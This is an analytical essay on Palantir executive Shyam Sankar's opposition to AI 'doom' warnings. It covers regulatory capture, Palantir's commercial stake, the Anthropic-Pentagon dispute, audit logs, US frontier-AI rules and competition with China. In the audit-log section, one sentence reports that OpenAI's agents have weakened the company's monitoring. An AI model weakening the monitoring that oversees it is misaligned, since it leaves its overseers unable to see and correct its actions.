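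One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, suggested that a large company may want the law to require what it already does, so that it spends nothing extra while its competitors have to catch up. Exempting small firms doesn't answer this version of the charge, because it also applies to competition between large companies. SB 53 largely requires things that the more careful labs were already doing, so it could burden a careless large rival more than it burdens Anthropic. Whether that is capture depends on whether the practices are good, since the purpose of the law is to make careless companies adopt good practices.

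Wei and colleagues also asked how companies influence policy. Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials think about, came up in 15 of the interviews, and lobbying and other direct advocacy in 13. Experts raised industry's influence over academic research in ten interviews and companies' control over what officials get to know in nine. Talk of catastrophe could be a form of agenda-setting, but most of the paper's examples are of arguments against regulation, such as companies telling officials that it would mean losing an "AI arms race" with China. Another example is the claim that "the builders" aren't afraid of AI because they really understand it. Sankar makes a similar argument when he answers doubts about his motives by saying that he builds things every day.

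The study is small, and people from the labs might have given a different account. It is still better evidence than accusations by interested parties. Wei and colleagues caution that corporate accusations of capture often serve the accuser's interests.

Some critics outside the political right also suspect that doom is a business strategy. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes this argument for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that campaigns against harm from automated decisions. In 1953, he writes, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to answer bad news about smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives found a new method, which is to talk about future catastrophes so that politicians forget about discrimination and deepfakes today. In September 2023 the president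 of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the labs' language about extinction and praised their voluntary rules. A few months later, Kayser-Bril says, she pushed to weaken the European Union's AI Act. He also points out that none of the executives who called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 observed one.

Kayser-Bril thinks fear of extinction produces too little regulation, while Miller and Sacks think it produces too much. A lab might conceivably want both weak rules on present harms and strict licensing for newcomers, but no single outcome can confirm every version of the charge. Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing, and he doesn't show that von der Leyen would have defended a stronger law if nobody had mentioned extinction. He also has to explain why other dangerous industries never tried the same tactic. By his own account, the nuclear industry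 has always played down the risk of catastrophe.

### What Palantir gains

If motives count against the labs, they count against Palantir too. Douthat politely made this point to Sankar. He said Palantir keeps having to decide whom to trust with a powerful technology, so it is in Sankar's interest to convince himself that he only has to worry about moral stakes that are "always going to be somewhat constrained", and that nobody is building Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

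Sankar replied that Palantir is "explicitly not building Skynet" and that the labs have all had to build software around their models. ChatGPT, he said, is itself a software interface to a model, and more advanced uses will need both better models and more software. This may well be true, but it is an odd defense against a charge of self-interest, because Palantir sells that kind of software. It also doesn't address the moral question, since good software could make a dangerous model more dangerous by connecting it to the world.

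He had just compared AI to electricity. He told Douthat that generating power isn't valuable in itself, and that the value was in the machine tools that ran on it. In this analogy, the labs are power stations and Palantir makes the tools. On a 2026 earnings call he used a railway analogy instead and called tokens, the units of text that models process and labs charge for, "the new coal". Palantir's AI platform is the train, according to Constellation Research's *Palantir*.

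One supplier's coal is much like another's, so suppliers have to compete on price, which is good for buyers and bad for suppliers. Suppose a hospital will pay a fixed amount for a system that needs both a model and software to connect it to patient records. If only one model is good enough, its maker can raise the price and take most of the money. If five models are good enough, their makers have to compete on price, and more is left for the software company. Palantir therefore gains when customers see models as interchangeable. On the same call, Sankar said that within 24 hours of installing Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra, a model whose weights anyone can download, Palantir had found five real tasks on which it beat frontier models. He didn't say in that remark how many tasks Palantir had tried.

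Palantir learned the risk of depending on one lab from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic began offering its models to the Pentagon through Palantir in 2024 and started working with the Pentagon directly in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Relations broke down around January 2026. According to Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, Palantir told the Pentagon that Anthropic was asking whether the military had used its models in the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with any industry partner.

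The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", and Amodei said he could not accept that "in good conscience". The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and signed a deal with OpenAI. Gioino (2026) explains in *Palantir CEO’s rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company* that Palantir might have had to rebuild its platform around other models in the middle of its contracts. An appeals court upheld the label in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

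Sankar told Stratechery that Palantir was "stuck in the middle" but that he doesn't regret working with Anthropic. The two companies still work together, though he said Palantir has put a lot of work since the dispute into letting customers swap models safely. Anthropic gave up a powerful customer rather than drop its restrictions, which counts against the charge that it issues doom warnings to raise money. However, those restrictions concerned weapons and surveillance rather than extinction.

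Doom warnings threaten Palantir's position because they could lead governments to see the most capable models as something like nuclear material and restrict who can release them. Models that anyone can download would be an early target. If those were restricted, Palantir would have fewer suppliers, and the remaining labs could charge it more. Karp urged the Trump administration in July 2026 not to ban open models (Moriarty, 2026, *Palantir CEO warns US against Europe's AI regulation path*).

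Palantir is also active in Washington. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by a watchdog group, puts its lobbying at over $9 million in 2025 and about $6 million in the first half of 2026. The Defense Department committed $716 million to Palantir in the 2025 fiscal year and nearly $1 billion in the first part of the next. Gregory Barbaccia, a former Palantir head of intelligence, is now the White House's chief AI officer. The Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Palantir’s Expanding Influence Operation* (2025) found that the company had hired veterans of the White House, the Defense Department, the CIA and Congress. This is at least as good an example of seeking political power as anything in Sankar's op-ed. It is also ordinary for a big defense contractor, and it has no bearing on whether he is right that AI won't kill us.

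## Sankar's case against restrictive rules and his argument from China

Sankar's op-ed for Fox News is the closest thing he has to a policy platform. In it he calls for "No new compliance theater", a term for procedures that look careful but protect nobody. He also rejects "AI governance" committees, which he thinks slow work down and shift power to managers. He wants nurses, factory technicians and logistics coordinators to shape policy instead of academics, consultants and lawyers. His model is Toyota, which has run a scheme for factory workers to suggest ideas for more than 70 years.

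Most of this is about how organizations run themselves, and the op-ed doesn't name any laws. Sankar's principle is good for deciding how a hospital uses AI but poor for deciding what a frontier lab may release, because front-line workers have no special knowledge of unreleased models.

Sankar also wants the government to pay attention to AI's effects. In the op-ed, he argues that when AI doubles a worker's output, the worker should get some of the gain through pay and equity. He blames policy choices in the 1970s for breaking the link between productivity and wages, but doesn't propose a policy in the op-ed to restore it.

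### The rules he accepts

Sankar was friendlier to regulation in April 2023, when he testified at the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). When Senator Joe Manchin asked about guardrails, Sankar replied that AI isn't viable without trust and said, "I would welcome a regulatory approach to this." In his written statement, *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity* (2023), he asked for continuous testing and a lasting audit trail. He also wanted the United States to lead in writing a regulatory and ethical framework for military AI: "If we do not set the tone and the rules, our adversaries will."

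Sankar's advice to the senators on testing was to "field to learn", which means giving AI to soldiers as early as possible and fixing problems with them as they appear. He also wanted the Pentagon to attack its own systems deliberately, because only then would it learn what a rigorous test looks like. This is a sensible way to improve software whose early failures are small, but much less so if one early failure could be a catastrophe.

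Sankar also defends human judgment in war. He told Douthat that he is skeptical of fighting without people because war isn't a game with fixed rules. He also said soldiers need an "Iron Man suit" that makes them better at their jobs.

### The passport files

Sankar's favorite safeguard is the audit log. Douthat had admitted to some relief that the authorities can't keep up with all the data they hold, because combining it might end privacy. In reply, Sankar described government employees who looked up the passport records of Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama. The system logged each search, reviewers saw that the employees had no permissible reason for it, and they quickly lost their jobs. That system wasn't Palantir's, but in *#288 Shyam Sankar* (2026), an episode of Shawn Ryan's podcast, he says Palantir's software keeps logs that nobody can alter. He adds that some institutions avoid Palantir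 because its protections are too strong for them.

The method has four steps.

1. A person signs in under their own name and opens a file.
2. The system records this where the person can't edit it.
3. Somebody else compares the record with what the person's job requires.
4. If there was no good reason, the person is punished, and colleagues who hear about it are less tempted.

The real case, which came to light in March 2008, was messier than Sankar's version. Three State Department contractors had opened Obama's file, and two lost their jobs. A trainee who opened Clinton's file got a reprimand. Senior officials learned of the searches only when a reporter asked. The department's inspector general then checked the files of 150 well-known people and found that someone had opened 127 of them at least once since 2002. Some of those searches were probably legitimate, but hardly anyone had been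 reading the logs that recorded them.

Douthat saw this weakness and suggested that the people running an agency can decide whether to look for abuses at all. Sankar called this "a little bit of a nihilistic view" and pointed out that statutes require agencies to check. That is a fair answer, but his preferred safeguard then depends on a law requiring powerful people to check for abuses when they might rather not.

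After-the-fact oversight works well against misuse by people who have reputations and careers to lose, particularly when the harm is limited. Snooping in passport files is wrong, but it did Clinton and Obama little lasting damage, and the scandal gave the State Department a chance to fix its controls.

AI safety advocates worry about cases where the fourth step comes too late. Jason Matheny, then head of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that does much of its work for the Pentagon, testified beside Sankar in 2023. He feared that people would use AI to develop biological weapons for which there is no reliable defense. He wanted a licensing regime, with guarantees of security before developers deploy the most capable models, and a stop to companies freely sharing such models. Once someone has downloaded a model, its maker can't take it back, and a log of the download doesn't help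 much.

The problem already exists in Sankar's own field. According to Stan, Sankar's CBS interviewer asked him about an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Even a perfect log of who approved such a strike and on what information couldn't undo the strike.

Logs also work partly because people are afraid of getting caught and losing their jobs, a deterrent that doesn't apply to AI agents. OpenAI's agents have already weakened the company's monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that people's ability to monitor AI is "eroding fast", according to *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a weekly roundup of AI news.

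Besides logs, Sankar relies on lawyers who decide beforehand whether an agency may have the data, which he told Douthat is the first line of defense. So he already accepts that some things need prior permission. Matheny wanted to apply the same principle to releasing very capable models. Whether that is reasonable depends on how dangerous the models are, and a principle about bureaucracy can't settle that question.

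### His position on actual measures

Sankar has clearly opposed a few specific proposals. In 2023, some AI experts and industry leaders called for a six-month pause in AI development. He asked the Senate what would be different in "five months and 29 days", other than "ceding the advantage to the adversary". In a July 2026 Bloomberg interview, *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Talks Defense Tech Adoption*, he criticized a proposed moratorium on data centers in New York. He made his accusation of a coup during September's campaign to slow AI down.

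Sankar doesn't appear to have taken a public position on the state laws for frontier labs, on whether Congress should override them, or on government testing of models before release. His chief executive, Karp, talks about regulation more generally. Moriarty reports Karp's view that Europe has "regulated itself out of business", but that doesn't show what Sankar thinks of a California disclosure law.

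The rules in force at the end of 2026 are a patchwork. Illinois now has a law on frontier AI, as do California and New York, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, published a draft federal bill. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks and bar states for three years from "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Federal override of state laws was still in dispute in late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every attempt at it since December 2025.

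The federal government has acted without a new statute. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed off the market until 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

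The most restrictive American measure of the year, the order against Anthropic, came from an administration whose president calls fears of extinction a hoax. The state laws mostly require companies to write and publish documents, which Sankar might well call compliance theater. The order took two products away from paying customers for 19 days. It also seems to be the kind of rule he should like least, because officials made the decision without clear public standards. Any criticism he has made of it has been far less prominent than his criticism of effective altruists.

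### Data centers

In practice, Sankar worries most about restrictions on building. In *Palantir CTO says the power grid is a bigger AI threat* (2026), a Fox News interview from July, he names electricity and the backlash against data centers as the immediate obstacles to American AI. He told Bloomberg that the gravest threat is "not homicide, it's suicide", by which he means failing to turn AI into economic value.

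Sankar is right that the backlash is real. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centers and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). But opponents mostly cite utility bills, water use and air pollution, which they would object to even if nobody had ever warned that AI could cause human extinction.

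Some politicians combine the two concerns. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a federal ban on new data centers until Congress passes laws that make AI safe, share its gains and stop it from raising utility prices. They described the bill as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity". According to *AI populism's safety problem*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, the bill is badly thought out and the populist turn isn't going quite as traditional AI safety advocates had hoped.

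Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes both sides of the argument over such bans. Holly Buck thinks a moratorium would change where AI gets built and who can use it without stopping its development. Aaron Regunberg sees it as the only leverage the public has to force democratic control over AI. Buck's objection is close to Sankar's, and it is a good one, because a ban on buildings would affect both a hospital's tool for summarizing notes and a superintelligence project, and a project with enough money can move abroad.

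### The argument from China

Sankar's argument from China is scattered over several interviews. Put together, it runs like this.

1. China is concentrating on use. He told Douthat that he doesn't think the Chinese "have the same AGI fantasies we do", and that their explicit strategy is to be the best at putting AI to work for economic value.
2. China is already improving faster. The op-ed puts growth in manufacturing productivity at 6% a year in China and 0.4% in America.
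3. Industrial strength prevents wars. He told Ryan that the United States has about eight days of weapons for a major conflict and needs closer to 800, and that 80% of its generic drugs come from China.
4. America will therefore lose prosperity, and the ability to deter an attack, if it delays AI or spends its effort on the wrong things.

Sankar said in 2023 that a pause would help America's adversaries, and he has said that belief in AGI gets in the way of useful work. It is easy to infer from these statements that doom warnings help China, but he doesn't seem to have said so outright.

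Official statistics partly support his two figures. US Bureau of Labor Statistics data show that output per hour in American factories has barely grown since about 2010, so 0.4% reasonably describes the recent trend. China's statistics bureau reports that output per worker across the whole economy grew by 5.7% in 2023 and 4.9% in 2024. But China doesn't publish a directly comparable series for factories, so 6% is plausible but hard to confirm.

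The figures don't establish Sankar's case against AI regulation. American factory productivity stalled more than a decade before any state regulated frontier AI, so AI rules can't have caused the stall. Chinese factories also started with much lower output per worker, and it is easier to grow quickly by adopting machines that already exist elsewhere. The gap may be a good reason to invest in automation, as the op-ed urges, but it isn't evidence against requiring OpenAI to publish a safety plan.

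The first step is also only partly true. Beijing's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 does aim to spread AI through the economy, but DeepSeek's founder says his goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has talked about building superintelligence.

Sankar's claim that China isn't chasing AGI, if true, also weakens his own argument. The usual case against slowing down is that China would get to AGI first. If China isn't trying to, America would lose little ground on AGI by slowing frontier development. Slow adoption would hurt America, but on that point Sankar criticizes the labs' obsession with AGI as much as he criticizes anyone who wants to restrain them.

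### What a rule would cost against China

According to Constantin, Sankar told Stratechery that Chinese labs are behind the frontier for now. If so, how much a rule matters depends on what it slows.

If a rule makes every new model wait one month for testing, the labs keep working on the next model in the meantime, so the delays don't accumulate and America stays eight months ahead in what the public can use. If a rule instead halves the speed of American research, America would make only six months' worth of progress each year while China made twelve, and America's lead would be gone in a year and a half.

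Sankar's China argument is therefore a serious objection to a one-sided slowdown but a weak one to pre-release testing. Even a one-sided slowdown might help China less than it seems. Sankar says Chinese open models come mostly from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. If so, slower American progress would also leave Chinese labs with less to copy.

Some restrictions might widen America's lead over China. Matheny favored export controls on AI chips, and he thought the best argument for a pause was that American labs needed time to stop adversaries from stealing their models. Since November 2026 the United States has also required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times (2026), the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases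 to double to a year or more if it loses all access to that computing power.

China also regulates AI. Sankar told the Senate that Chinese generative models must "display socialist characteristics" and must not enable the overthrow of the state. He argued that the United States should keep its lead so that such constraints don't become the world's standard. China's example also shows that a country can put heavy demands on its AI companies and still produce strong competitors. But those demands are mainly about political control, so they don't show that Beijing would accept burdensome precautions against catastrophe.

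Recent diplomacy offers a little evidence on that. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced an AI dialogue with Beijing and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, and China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks includes that agreement.

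None of this is binding, and the talks haven't produced a way to verify compliance. Matheny told the senators in 2023 that a pause both sides could verify would be "close to impossible" to negotiate. Still, the talks make it harder to assume that China would refuse any limit America proposed.

Racing is also dangerous because if each country believes the other is about to overtake it, both have a reason to skip tests, which makes an accident more likely whoever is ahead. Wisdom of Crowds' *What Does Palantir Believe In* makes a related charge that Karp's mission to defend the West raises the risk of conflict between world powers. Sankar's stated answer to the risk of war is deterrence, and he told Douthat that the point is to build technologies that dissuade the next fight. Deterring deliberate attacks does not prevent a system from failing by accident.

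Finally, a rule for a few frontier developers needn't slow down a factory or a hospital. The main duties in California's and New York's laws apply only to the biggest developers, not to a maker of submarine parts. That manufacturer could still suffer if the government withdrew a model it depended on, as Anthropic's customers found in June. But if the Pentagon's switch away from Anthropic went as smoothly as Sankar says, his customers can cope with quite strict rules on any one lab.
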